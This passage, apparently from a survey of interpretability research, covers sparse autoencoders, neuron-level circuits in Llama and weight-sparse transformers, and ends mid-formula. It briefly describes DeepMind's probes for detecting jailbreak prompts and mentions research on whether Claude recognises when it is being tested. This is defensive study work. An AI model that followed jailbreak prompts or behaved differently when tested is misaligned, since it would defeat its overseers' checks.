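One of its features responds to Arabic script. Arabic script makes up 0.13% of the tokens in the training text but 81% of the tokens that activate the feature. That share rises from 25% when the feature is barely active to 98% when it is strongly active. The feature does not respond to some Arabic, such as the prefix "al-", which activates a different Arabic feature instead.

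Researchers who looked only at neurons would have missed this feature. Bricken and colleagues searched the 20 examples that most activated each neuron and found Arabic script in only one example, for one neuron. The feature's direction gives substantial weight to 27 neurons, and the neuron most correlated with the feature responds to a mixture of non-English languages.

They also tested the feature's effect on the output. Ablating it made the model worse at predicting Arabic script. When they gave the model the numbers from 1 to 10 and held the feature at its highest observed value, the model generated text that matched the feature's label. The SAE had learned only from the layer's activations, without information about how the model used them, so these effects are independent evidence for the label.

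Bricken and colleagues chose the Arabic feature partly because it is easy to test, so it may not be typical. To compare features with neurons more generally, one of the researchers, Adam Jermyn, rated 162 randomly chosen features and neurons without knowing which were which. He looked at examples from the whole range of activations, not just the strongest ones. He scored each from 0 to 14 based on how confident he was in his interpretation, how specific it was, and how well it fitted the inputs and the effects on the output. The median score was 12 for features and 0 for neurons. He usually could not form a hypothesis about what a neuron represented.

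That is a very large difference, although it comes from one rater, who was on the team. The comparison also left out 460 of the 4,096 features because they were never or almost never active. Features also did better than neurons in a test with Claude as the judge. Claude read a description of each unit and picked out the words that the unit made more likely. It was right 74% of the time for features and 58% for neurons, compared with 50% for guessing.

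The neurons' scores are strong evidence that most neurons in this model don't stand for concepts. Nanda repeated the experiment on a similar model, and Bricken and colleagues published his results with their own. A single neuron accounted well for each of about 4% of his features. Another 4% needed two to ten neurons each, and the remaining 92% were spread over more. Concept neurons therefore exist in such models, but they stand for only a small share of the concepts that an SAE can find.

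### How much performance survives

A list of readable features could still leave out most of what the layer does. Bricken and colleagues therefore replaced the layer's activations with the SAE's reconstruction and measured how much worse the model became at predicting text. The SAE with 4,096 features preserved 79% of the MLP's contribution. For example, if removing the MLP raised the loss from 3 to 4, using the reconstruction would raise it to 3.21. The largest SAE, with 256 features per neuron, preserved 94.5%.

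These percentages include the contribution of every feature, even those nobody can interpret, so they overstate how much of the layer people understand. Bricken and colleagues also expect the remainder to be spread over many rare features, so each further gain requires more of them. A stricter test would replace each feature's activations with those predicted from its description. They estimated that this would cost between $12,500 and $25,000 for 100,000 features on a single passage of 4,096 tokens.

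### Millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet

Because the one-layer model was so simple, the method might not have worked on larger models. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, tried it on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model. They trained three SAEs on the residual stream halfway through the model, with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 features were active per token. About 65% of the features in the largest SAE were never active in a sample of 10 million tokens, which left roughly 12 million in use.

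The Golden Gate Bridge feature, which Anthropic used for its public demonstration, came from the largest SAE. It had the highest average activation of any feature on the opening sentence of the Wikipedia article about the bridge in every language shown, including Chinese, Russian and Greek. It also responded to photographs of the bridge, although the SAE was trained only on text. When Templeton and colleagues held the feature at ten times its highest normal activation, the model identified itself as the bridge.

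A feature for errors in computer code is better evidence, because its label predicts more specific effects. It responded to a misspelled variable name in three programming languages but not to the same misspelling in English prose. It also responded to other mistakes, such as division by zero. When the researchers raised its activation, the model reported an error in a correct program. When they gave the model a faulty program and set the feature to a large negative value, the model predicted the result the program would have produced without the fault. Another feature represented addition, and raising its activation made the model give 3 as the result of a function that multiplied 1 by 2.

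Templeton and colleagues also tested features at their normal strengths. They had the model continue a passage in which John says he wants to be alone, ending with "John feels". Removing the feature for wanting to be alone or the one for sadness reduced the model's preference for "sad" over "happy" more than removing any other feature did. This is good evidence that the model uses these features when it processes ordinary text.

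The features rarely corresponded to single neurons. In a random sample from the smallest SAE, 82% had no correlation above 0.3 with any neuron in the earlier layers, so the concepts the SAEs found in Sonnet were mostly in directions that combine many neurons. Claude 3 Opus, a larger model than Sonnet, wrote and tested descriptions for 100 random features and 100 random neurons, and the features were significantly easier to describe.

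### The missing part of the reconstruction

Templeton and colleagues report that their reconstructions explained at least 65% of the variance in Sonnet's activations. Some of the remaining variance, which could be as much as 35%, may be noise, but some of it is certainly information. Sonnet could list all the boroughs of London, yet even the largest SAE had features for only about 60% of them. The model could still represent a borough that lacks its own feature by combining broader features, just as "large city that is not a capital" and "in New York State" together identify New York City.

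Whether a concept has its own feature depends largely on how often it occurs. Frequently mentioned chemical elements almost always had features, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Templeton and colleagues estimate that finding a feature for a concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would take an SAE with about a billion active features. They think they were probably several orders of magnitude short of a full list, and that finding all the features in every layer would take much more computing power than training Sonnet did.

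These gaps are a problem for anyone who wants to explain a model completely. They matter less for the claim that some parts are understandable, because the code-error feature has the predicted effects regardless of what else the SAE has missed.

### Splitting and absorption

Larger SAEs also divide concepts that smaller ones represent with a single feature. A "San Francisco" feature in the smallest Sonnet SAE became two features in the next one and eleven in the largest. Bricken and colleagues call this feature splitting. One of their SAEs for the one-layer model had more than a hundred features that responded mainly to the word "the" in different contexts, such as physics and mathematics.

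Splitting sometimes reveals a real distinction. The smallest SAE for the one-layer model had one feature for base64, a way of writing computer data as letters and digits. The next larger SAE had three. One responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third, which at first seemed to follow no rule, responded to base64 strings that encode ordinary text, a distinction nobody had thought to look for.

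Bricken and colleagues compare SAEs of different sizes to views of the same model at different resolutions. That is a reasonable defence if the finer features are useful. But on this view, we can't use an SAE to determine how many concepts a layer contains, or whether "the" in physics text is one concept or a combination of two.

Absorption is a more damaging problem because it makes a feature's label wrong in ways that are hard to notice. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, summarise an example from Chanin and colleagues (2024). An SAE may have a general feature for words that start with L and a specific one for "lion". The specific feature can also encode that "lion" starts with L, which leaves the general feature inactive even though the word fits that feature's label.

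The training loss encourages this. In the two-neuron example, legal text and numbers needed activations of 2 and 1, for a penalty of 0.3. A single feature pointing directly at (2, 1) would need an activation of only √5, or about 2.24, for a penalty of about 0.22. If the combination occurs often enough, giving it its own feature lowers the SAE's loss. Someone who relied on the "legal text" feature would then miss legal text that contains numbers. Similarly, the GPT-2 XL neuron labeled "days of the week" did not respond to Thursday.

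### Different features from each training run

If SAEs discovered the concepts a model uses, two SAEs with different random starting weights should find the same ones. Paulo and Belrose trained pairs of SAEs on the same activations in the same order. They matched the features one to one and counted two matched features as shared if both their encoder and decoder weights pointed in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Two SAEs of about 32,000 features each, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared only 42% of their features. Two with about 131,000 features each, trained on the much larger Llama 3 8B, shared 30%.

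Even with nine SAEs trained on Pythia, about 35% of the features in each still had no counterpart in any of the others. Many of these features were easy to interpret, including one for abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases. Each SAE therefore misses understandable features that another would find. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE gives a useful way to divide up the activations, not a universal list of the model's features.

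These percentages do not apply directly to Anthropic's experiments. Most of the SAEs that Paulo and Belrose trained kept a fixed number of the most active features, while Anthropic's used ReLU with a penalty on total activation. Paulo and Belrose found that SAEs with such a penalty were more stable, and earlier studies of GPT-2 had reported overlaps of more than 90% for smaller ones. Bricken and colleagues compared SAEs for two separately trained language models. The median correlation between a feature and its closest match in the other model was 0.72, compared with 0.46 for neurons. But their measure was less strict, because it allowed several features to share one match.

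A later study suggests that the unstable features matter less than their number implies. In *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) estimated how likely each feature was to reappear in another run, across several models and types of SAE. The stable features accounted for most of the SAEs' ability to reconstruct activations and preserve the model's predictions. The unstable ones had little effect individually and mostly responded to rare, superficial patterns in the text.

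Gerasimov and colleagues found structure in the unstable features too. Using artificial data with known features, they showed that different runs could recover the same small region of activation space but describe it with different directions, much as two maps of a town can use different grids. This answers the charge that SAEs invent structure. But it also means that, for this part of the model, runs reproduce groups of directions rather than individual ones, so a label for any one direction depends partly on chance.

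### Readable features in a random network

SAEs can also find readable features in a network that has learned nothing. Bricken and colleagues tested this by shuffling the weights of their one-layer model and training an SAE on the result. Many of the SAE's features responded to a single token, such as "file" or "nature". Others responded to seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable kinds of text, such as computer code, and the researchers could not make sense of them. They concluded that training had given the original model a richer structure.

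Heap and colleagues later found that automated scores often fail to show this difference. The two results are compatible because a feature that responds to one word is very easy to describe, so a random network with many such features may score well even though it has no abstract concepts. Ablation and steering are better tests because we have no reason to expect that a feature for Arabic script in a random network would make Arabic words more likely.

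Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out another way high average ratings can mislead. An SAE with 4,096 features for a layer of 512 neurons could use 3,584 features for specific pairs of words and the other 512 to reconstruct everything in an unreadable way. People would understand 87.5% of the features but almost none of what the layer does. Smith and colleagues recommend giving more weight to features that are active more often. Anthropic's SAEs were not this bad, since ablating individual readable features changed the predictions, but a median score of 12 out of 14 doesn't measure how much of the computation the typical feature performs.

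### Google DeepMind's negative results

Google DeepMind's interpretability team, which had worked extensively on SAEs, published these criticisms in a 2025 post about whether SAEs are useful in practice. Smith and colleagues reasoned that if SAEs had found the right concepts, they should help with some task that people already care about. The task they chose was detecting harmful requests to Google's model Gemma 2 9B.

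The competing method was a linear probe, a simple classifier that learns one direction from labelled examples. Smith and colleagues trained this probe and several SAE-based classifiers on 4,046 prompts. Some harmful prompts contained jailbreaks, which are instructions meant to make a model ignore its rules. Some harmless prompts looked harmful, such as requests to count the words in a dangerous question. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks and disguises that had not appeared in training.

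They measured performance by how reliably a classifier ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is chance. The linear probe scored 1.0 on the training prompts and above 0.999 on the unfamiliar ones. No single SAE feature could fit the training data well. A classifier that used about 20 features could, and it also did well on new prompts of the same kind, but it did noticeably worse on the unfamiliar ones. The researchers had expected the opposite, because a classifier built on a few meaningful concepts should be less likely to learn accidental patterns. Training the SAEs further on conversations closed only about half the gap.

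Smith and colleagues also trained a linear probe on the SAE's reconstruction. It scored 0.048 lower than the probe on the real activations on unfamiliar prompts, but less than 0.001 lower on the training prompts. The part of the activations that the SAE failed to reconstruct therefore contained information that helped the probe recognise harmful intent in new situations.

The SAE did help expose a flaw in the data. In an early version of the experiment, a feature for question marks separated the two classes well because only the harmless prompts contained questions. Smith and colleagues removed this and other accidental differences, which the linear probe would probably have exploited. But *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (2025), which studied the same kind of detection on many datasets, found that simpler methods could also uncover such flaws, and that adding SAEs to a collection of standard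 classifiers did not consistently improve performance.

SAEs have also had trouble with steering. Templeton and colleagues compared their features with directions found by subtracting the activations for a few contrasting examples, and in most cases only the features changed the model's behaviour as expected. They warned that the simpler method might do better with more examples. But Smith and colleagues cite later work by Wu and colleagues in which SAEs steered poorly, and similar results by Farrell and colleagues on removing knowledge from a model.

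Google DeepMind's team gave fundamental SAE research a lower priority after these results. The team no longer expected SAEs to transform the field and suspected that researchers had invested too much in them, though it did not consider them useless.

The results are more encouraging for finding concepts in directions than for SAEs. The successful linear probe is a direction in activation space, and it recognised harmful intent in prompts unlike those it was trained on. Smith and colleagues caution that this direction might combine many concepts instead of representing a single one that the model uses. A probe's accuracy also shows only that its direction correlates with a concept.

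### What remains of the case for SAEs

Sam Marks, a researcher who uses SAEs, objected that the experiment did not test the main promise of SAEs. He argued that even a perfect SAE might not produce a better classifier, because depending on only a few concepts might not help a classifier generalise. Another reader pointed out that the model's own concept might differ slightly from the one in the researchers' labels. A linear probe learns whatever matches the labels, so it has an advantage even if an SAE has found the concept the model uses. A fairer test would be to predict the model's behaviour, such as whether it will refuse a request.

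These are good objections to treating one experiment as decisive. A member of the DeepMind team replied that the experiment was only part of the reason for the change. Several other applications had failed, SAEs had many known defects, and the successes seemed narrow. If SAEs had been as good as people hoped, useful applications should have been easier to find.

Marks also described a use of SAEs for which a linear probe is no obvious substitute. Suppose a classifier has learned to rely on a person's gender when it should be judging their profession. If researchers have no examples that separate the two, they can't train a probe for gender alone, but they can look through the SAE's features and remove those about gender. Marks and his colleagues did this successfully. Deleting gendered words from the text later turned out to work well too, which made the demonstration less impressive. Marks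 still expects the approach to help where no such shortcut exists.

Some of the defects may be fixable. Smith and colleagues mention Matryoshka SAEs, which modestly change the training loss and seem to have reduced absorption considerably. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study of many datasets, says it is reasonable to pursue more ambitious versions of SAEs, as long as this isn't confused with believing that the current ones are great.

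By the end of 2025, Google DeepMind's team had moved further from the original ambition of reverse-engineering whole models. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda (2025) described the team's shift to tasks with measurable results. He drew on Anthropic's research into whether Claude Sonnet recognises when it is being tested, in which simple steering had worked better than more complex methods.

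Researchers still used SAEs in 2026, including in Anthropic's examination of Claude Mythos Preview. Barez and colleagues treat SAEs as an established way to extract features, but list duplicate features, splitting, absorption and instability among their unsolved problems. Many researchers now see SAEs as something like a clustering algorithm, which sorts activations into useful groups that the model itself may not use. Marks is content with this, as he had never been convinced that a complete and exact account of a model would be much more valuable than an approximate one. The results up to 2026 are a serious setback for researchers who hoped to check every concept in a model for danger, because they needed a complete list.

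## Tracing answers through individual neurons in language models

The shortcomings of sparse autoencoders led some researchers back to neurons. Neurons need no extra training and leave no reconstruction error, because they are the units the model computes with. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta with 8 billion weights and 458,752 MLP neurons. They asked which neurons affect one particular kind of answer and how few of them are enough to produce it, whereas Bills and colleagues had tried to say what each neuron of GPT-2 XL responds to in any text.

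### Estimating each neuron's contribution

The most direct method would be to change one neuron at a time and rerun the model, but this is slow with nearly half a million neurons. Gradients give an estimate for all of them at once. Suppose the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" or "is". It first gives every possible next token a raw score, called a logit, and then converts the logits into probabilities. Let m be the logit of "are" minus the logit of "is". Arora and colleagues compared each neuron's activation v on the original text x with its activation on an altered text x′, here "The parent", and multiplied the difference by the gradient of m:

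contribution = (v(x) − v(x′)) × ∂m/∂v

If a neuron's activation is 3 for "The parents" and 1 for "The parent", and m rises by 0.2 for each unit of activation, the neuron's estimated contribution is (3 − 1) × 0.2 = 0.4.

A gradient accurately estimates the effect of small changes only, and the activation may change a lot between the two texts. One remedy, integrated gradients, averages the gradient over several steps from one activation to the other. This takes longer, and the estimates can be noisy in deep models. Arora and colleagues got better results with RelP (relevance patching), which runs the model normally but treats the attention weights, the factor that rescales each token's vector, and part of the MLP's nonlinear function as constants when it calculates the gradient. Llama's nonlinear function, SiLU, multiplies its input by a number between 0 and 1 that depends on the input. For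 an input of 2, this number is about 0.88, so the output is about 1.76. RelP treats the 0.88 as a constant, so it calculates the gradient as if the function multiplied every input by 0.88.

Each MLP neuron in Llama multiplies two numbers that both depend on the token's vector. If the numbers are 2 and 3, the activation is 6. But multiplying each number by its own gradient gives 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12, which counts the activation twice. RelP halves the gradient here so that the contributions add up to the activation. Arora and colleagues used these approximations only to rank the neurons, then tested the highest-ranked ones in the unmodified model.

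### Two hundred neurons for verb agreement

They called the highest-ranked neurons the circuit, C, and judged it by two measures:

faithfulness = (m(C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

completeness = (m(M without C) − m(∅)) ÷ (m(M) − m(∅))

Here m(M) is the average logit difference in the intact model. The researchers measured m(C) with every neuron outside the circuit set to its average activation, m(M without C) with only the circuit's neurons set to their averages, and m(∅) with all neurons set to their averages. Suppose the logit difference is 5 in the intact model and 1 with all neurons set to their averages. If it is 4.8 with only the circuit intact and 1.2 with only the other neurons intact, faithfulness is 3.8/4 = 0.95 and completeness is 0.2/4 = 0.05.

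A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Despite the name, lower completeness is better, because a value of 0 means that the neurons outside the circuit cannot do the task on their own. Both measures are necessary because a faithful circuit can still have high completeness if other neurons can do the same task.

The main test used four types of sentence in which a verb has to agree with its subject. After "The secretaries near the cars", for example, the model has to choose "have" over "has". For each type, Arora and colleagues ranked the neurons on 300 pairs of sentences and tested the circuit on another 40 pairs. About 200 neurons, less than 0.05% of the model's MLP neurons, were enough for nearly perfect scores on both measures. Circuits built from SAE features needed about as many units. Neurons were also competitive with SAE features in two of Google's Gemma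 2 models.

The 200 neurons account only for what the MLPs contribute, because the attention heads worked normally throughout. The neurons were also tested only on held-out sentences of the same form as those used to rank them. The circuit is more complicated than the number of neurons suggests. A person could examine 200 neurons one by one, but when Arora and colleagues removed connections between the 1,000 highest-ranked neurons, a faithfulness above 0.8 still required about 100,000 connections, which is too many to examine this way.

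### Before or after the second matrix

Earlier comparisons had made neurons look much worse than SAE features, partly because researchers measured neurons at the MLP's output, after its second matrix has mixed the activations together. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves. When they ranked neurons with integrated gradients, this change alone made the circuits about 100 times smaller at similar scores.

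They attribute the difference to the nonlinear function, which makes the neuron axes special but not the axes of the MLP's output. If one neuron carries the information that the subject is plural, the second matrix spreads it over thousands of output entries, so a circuit built from those entries needs many of them in place of that one neuron. Some of the evidence against neurons therefore comes from units that, like the BERT entries, are not neurons in the relevant sense.

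### From Dallas to Texas to Austin

Naming the capital of the state that contains a given city is harder than making a verb agree with its subject. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) had already studied how Claude 3.5 Haiku, then Anthropic's lightweight commercial model, completes the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is". The model answers "Austin", but it could have memorised the answer without working out that the state is Texas.

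Lindsey and colleagues trained a transcoder with 30 million features and used those features instead of the model's own neurons. A transcoder is a relative of the SAE that learns to imitate what the MLPs compute instead of reconstructing their activations. For this sentence, "Dallas" features activated "Texas" features, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". A shortcut that bypassed this chain also contributed to the answer.

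They then tested the chain in Claude itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" features weakened the "Texas" features but hardly affected those for naming a capital, and the model answered with the capitals of other states. When they suppressed the "Texas" features and activated "California" features found with a similar sentence about Oakland, the model answered "Sacramento". This is strong evidence for the intermediate step, because a model that had only memorised the link between Dallas and Austin would be unlikely to name California's capital after this change.

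Lindsey and colleagues got satisfactory explanations from their method for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They chose their published examples from these successes, and estimated that even these explanations cover only a small fraction of what the model does.

Arora and colleagues looked for the same chain in the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a language model trained to follow instructions. They wrote 50 questions about state capitals. For the question about Dallas, 257 neurons each contributed at least 0.5% of the combined logits of the five most likely answers. The researchers picked 23 of these neurons by hand because their automatic labels were particularly meaningful, and sorted them into six groups: "Dallas", "Texas", "state", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin". Lindsey and colleagues had found the same six groups in a different model with a different method.

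Selecting the neurons by hand is a weakness, since someone who knows what to expect can probably find labels that fit in a list of 257 neurons. Steering provides a more independent check. Arora and colleagues multiplied the activations in each group by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, some factor changed the model's top answer in the way the group's role predicts. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, for example, the model named the capital of a different state. Steering the "state" group had no such effect.

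They also steered a single neuron, number 8079 in layer 23, which had the highest score in the "say a capital" group, on all 50 questions. By changing its activation to between zero and twice its normal value, they could switch the top answer from the capital to the state in most questions, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had found no such neuron in GPT-2 XL, so this is some of the best evidence that a single neuron in a language model can have a recognisable role. However, its role is to steer the answer towards a capital city, and the researchers tested it on only one kind of question.

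The same researchers later automated much of this work with *ADAG*, a system that sorts neurons with similar roles into groups and uses language models to describe each group. On the state-capital questions, its descriptions predicted which inputs mattered to a group about as well as descriptions written by people, with average correlations of 0.77 and 0.78. They predicted a group's effect on the output better, with 0.81 compared with 0.65. The system makes circuits of several hundred neurons easier to examine, but each description now covers a group rather than a single neuron.

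### What the same neurons do elsewhere

A small circuit shows which neurons matter for certain sentences, but not what those neurons do in other text. One of the three "say Austin" neurons has a label about words ending in "un", and one of the "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston. Llama's neurons can also have negative activations, which may have a different meaning from positive ones. Neuron 725 in layer 19, part of a verb-agreement circuit, has a label about chemical production for its positive activations and one about French verb forms such as "pourra" for its negative ones.

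Some neurons represent fewer unrelated concepts than they appear to. Arora and colleagues gave the model 10,000 addition problems, covering every pair of numbers from 0 to 99, and looked for neurons whose contribution depended on the last digit of the sum. They found at least one for each of the ten digits. Negative activations of neuron 10436 in layer 28 contributed mainly to sums ending in 7. The neuron's contribution was larger for a random sum ending in 7 than for another random sum about 99% of the time. The automatic label for these activations describes years ending in 7 in discussions of American presidents. A person who saw the neuron respond to both the addition problems and these discussions might call it polysemantic, although both involve numbers ending in 7.

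Patterns like this are easy to find by chance among so many neurons, so Arora and colleagues also looked for neurons that track the remainder after dividing the sum by other numbers. For 3, 7 and 9, which have no special role in decimal addition, no neuron did much better than chance.

In *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, Shabalin and Piotrowski (2026) measured more generally how consistent neurons are by testing how easily a neuron's examples can be told apart from those of other units. Neurons did about as well as transcoder features when the examples came only from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse when they came from the whole range. Across the whole range, a neuron's examples fell into several groups with different themes, a pattern Elhage and colleagues had also seen in their toy networks. A neuron can therefore have a clear role in a circuit where it is strongly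 active and still be polysemantic overall.

Shabalin and Piotrowski also found that many transcoder features are close copies of neurons. They examined 13 public transcoders for Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, and counted a feature as a copy if both its input and output weights closely matched those of one neuron. Copies made up a minority of the features but accounted for around half of all feature activations in the later layers, and more than 80% in the largest Gemma model. A copy was typically active about a third as often as its neuron, so it responded to only some of the texts that activated the neuron.

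When they retrained transcoders from different random weights, the features that copied neurons tended to reappear, while the others varied more. So the features these transcoders learned most reproducibly were already present in the neurons. This result is more favorable to the concept-neuron claim than the earlier SAE results, although some of those came from the residual stream, where a match was less likely.

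Many specific concepts still had no matching neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched for units that respond to 1,500 two-word phrases. For 75.6% of the phrases, the best transcoder feature was active on the phrase in its top example, while the figure for neurons was close to zero. Such phrases are common in text as a whole but rare in any one passage, which is the kind of feature one would expect a model to represent in superposition.

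Labels can also miss what a neuron depends on because the relevant words are far from the highlighted one. In a random sample of neurons from every layer of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, *ADAG* found that the eight preceding tokens were enough to explain a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Someone who looks only at the highlighted word and its neighbours may therefore miss the neuron's pattern.

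### Groups of neurons found without a chosen task

Arora and colleagues started with tasks that people had chosen, but a model's computation may not be divided into the same tasks. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) instead used data to find groups of neurons. They ran Llama 3.1 8B on 10 million prompts and recorded the five most influential neurons in each layer. They then linked neurons that appeared together unusually often and used an algorithm to divide the linked neurons into groups.

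A group of six neurons, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after the article "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction is "essential", but removing the group changes this to "crucial". Shilov and colleagues measured the effect on 8,000 prompts ending in "an" with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of predictions are identical and grows the more they differ. Removing the six neurons gave a median divergence of 4.99. When they instead kept these six and four others that are influential in a great many texts, and removed the rest of the 86,016 neurons in those layers, the median was only 0.053.

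Removing any one of the six had almost no effect because the others compensated. An experiment that ablated one neuron at a time would have suggested that none of them mattered. This supports the explanation that redundancy hid the role of labelled neurons in earlier tests. Not every group has this redundancy. In one that copies names from earlier in a text, removing a single neuron raised the average divergence from 0.05 to 7.37.

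Shilov and colleagues used another 10 million prompts to measure how often such groups matter. They counted a prompt as explained if a group of at most 128 neurons was necessary and sufficient for at least one layer's contribution. By this standard they explained 10.3% of the prompts, compared with 3% for random groups. Only 3.3% had a group that explained twelve or more layers. Of the groups that a language model classified, 42.3% completed common phrases, 19.5% made particular words less likely, and 3.7% retrieved information or calculated.

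These figures are probably too low, because Shilov and colleagues examined only the last token of each prompt and put each neuron in one group at a time. They also acknowledge that much of the remaining computation may not depend on small groups of neurons. Verb agreement and state capitals may be the kind of task for which a small circuit exists.

### A model with a thousandth of its weights

Another approach is to train a model to have few connections. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (November 2025), Gao, Rajaram and colleagues described small language models they had trained at OpenAI to write Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. They began with all the weights and gradually lowered the number they kept over the first half of training. In the sparsest models, only about one weight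 in 1,000 was nonzero.

Bricken and colleagues had found that limiting how many neurons are active was not enough. Gao and colleagues mainly limited the connections, although they also set three quarters of the activations to zero. A neuron with few connections can't easily collect information that is spread over many places, so this limit pushes training toward keeping each concept in one place.

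They then wrote 20 simple tasks in which the model has to choose between two possible next tokens. For each task, they trained a pruning algorithm to search for the smallest circuit that still performed the task to a fixed standard, with every part outside the circuit replaced by its average activation. The circuit's nodes were single neurons, single channels of attention heads, and the points where a component reads from or writes to one entry of the residual stream. The connections between nodes were individual non-zero weights.

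On average, these circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well. Removing a circuit from the model severely damaged performance on that circuit's task, so the circuits were necessary as well as sufficient.

### How the model closes a quotation mark

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, but the closing mark has to match the opening one. Gao and colleagues give the model's complete circuit for choosing the right closing mark. The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 connections.

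Two neurons in the first MLP layer respond to the token that opens the text. One is positive for both kinds of quotation mark, so it detects that there is a mark. The other is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one, so it identifies the kind. An attention head in a later layer uses the first neuron's signal to select a token, and copies the second neuron's signal from that token to the end of the text. The model predicts a double mark if the copied signal is positive and a single one if it is negative.

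An attention head scores each earlier token, raises e to the power of each score, and divides the results by their total to get the weights. In a made-up example, suppose the opening mark scores 6 and 20 other tokens score 0. The opening mark then gets a weight of e⁶ ÷ (e⁶ + 20), or about 0.95. If the second neuron's signal is +1 for a double mark, −1 for a single one, and 0 at all the other tokens, the head copies about +0.95 to the end for a double mark and about −0.95 for a single one.

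Every part of this circuit is explained, and the two neurons match concepts that any programmer would recognise. This refutes the claim that nobody could understand any part of a trained language model. But Gao and colleagues had trained the model to be easy to interpret, so the circuit is weaker evidence about ordinary models. They also found that only some of the circuit's nodes have exactly one meaning across all the training text. The two neurons and the two attention channels have a total of 41 connections to the rest of the model, and the circuit uses nine of them.

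### Predicting a mistake from a circuit

Gao and colleagues could test their understanding of a second circuit on new inputs. When the model reaches the end of a list in Python, it must write one closing bracket, or two if the list is inside another list. One attention channel detects opening brackets, and one attention head averages this signal over all the text so far. A second head then determines whether the average is high enough for two closing brackets.

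An average is a poor way to count brackets because it falls as the text gets longer, even if the number of brackets stays the same. Two opening brackets in ten tokens give an average of 0.2, but two in 100 tokens give only 0.02. Gao and colleagues therefore expected the model to fail on long nested lists. Both the pruned circuit and the complete model did, writing one closing bracket where they needed two. Gao and colleagues also expected that an extra opening bracket in an earlier comment would make the model write two closing brackets after a simple list, and it did.

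These predictions are more convincing than a good fit to the examples the researchers used to work out the circuit. There are still few successes, however. Gao and colleagues fully examined three circuits, chosen because they looked simple, and each took a researcher about a day. The third circuit tracks whether a variable holds a set or a piece of text, and they only partly separated it into understandable units. For more complex tasks, concepts were often still spread over several nodes that also did other things.

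### The cost in capability

Setting more weights to zero made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Gao and colleagues could get both smaller circuits and better predictions by making the model larger while keeping the same number of non-zero weights, which left each neuron with fewer connections. But their models needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computing power as ordinary models of similar ability. They also had trouble keeping circuits readable once a model had more than tens of millions of non-zero weights, and Barez and colleagues still described this as a challenge in late 2026. Llama 3.1 8B has hundreds of times as many non-zero weights.

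Gao and colleagues do not expect sparse models ever to compete with the most capable ordinary ones. They hope to build readable models about as capable as GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, find circuits in them, and look for the same circuits in more advanced models. They also think capable models may perform complex tasks in ways that have no simple description.

Another plan is to use a sparse model to interpret an ordinary one. Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary model, with extra components that translate the activations of one into those of the other. They changed the sparse model's signal for the kind of quotation mark, translated the change, and applied it to the ordinary model. This made the ordinary model much more likely to close a double quotation with a single quotation mark. A second experiment, about whether a line of code should end in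 a colon, had a weaker effect. The results suggest the two models represent these concepts in related ways. However, the sparse model was trained to match the ordinary one, and two small examples don't show that the match extends to whole circuits.

### Describing single weights

In a follow-up study, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026) examined individual weights of Gao and colleagues' model without first choosing a task. They set one MLP weight at a time to zero and recorded where in a large body of text the model's predictions changed most. A language model then wrote a short program specifying when that weight matters, for example after an opening quotation mark.

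To test a description, they restored the weight only at the places it picked out. The description passed if this recovered at least 75% of the lost performance and restoring the weight everywhere else recovered no more than 25%. It also had to pick out no more than half of all places, since a description that always applies would explain nothing. For example, if removing a weight raises the model's loss by 0.001, restoring it at the chosen places has to lower the loss by at least 0.00075.

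On the text used to write the descriptions, 37.3% of the sparse model's sampled non-zero weights passed. When Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim required reliable results on ten new portions of text, the share fell to 15%. For Pythia-70m, a small ordinary language model, the share fell from 12% to 0.4%. Because these two models differ in more than sparsity, a fairer comparison uses two models of the same design that another researcher had trained on simple stories. There, 9.6% of the weights passed in the sparse model and 1.5% in the ordinary one.

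Sparse training therefore seems to make individual weights easier to describe, especially those with the largest effects. About a quarter of those weights passed in the sparse models. But even in a model built to be readable, about 85% of the non-zero weights have no short description that holds up on new text. Some of them have effects too small to measure reliably, and some may do several things that one short description can't cover.

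## A 432-parameter network without a full explanation

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), which looks for mathematical explanations of what neural networks do, has tried to explain every part of networks far smaller than those of Gao and colleagues. ARC's *AlgZoo*, which Jacob Hilton posted in January 2026, is a collection of networks that ARC trained on simple algorithmic tasks. They have 8 to 1,408 parameters (weights and any biases). The largest network that ARC thinks it more or less fully understands has 32 parameters. ARC put substantial effort into another with 432 but could not fully explain it.

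### Finding the second-largest number

The networks that ARC has studied longest read a sequence of numbers and have to give the position of the second-largest. They are recurrent, which means that they read one number at a time and apply the same weights at every step. Their only memory is a list of d activations called the hidden state, h, which changes with each new number x:

h₀ = 0

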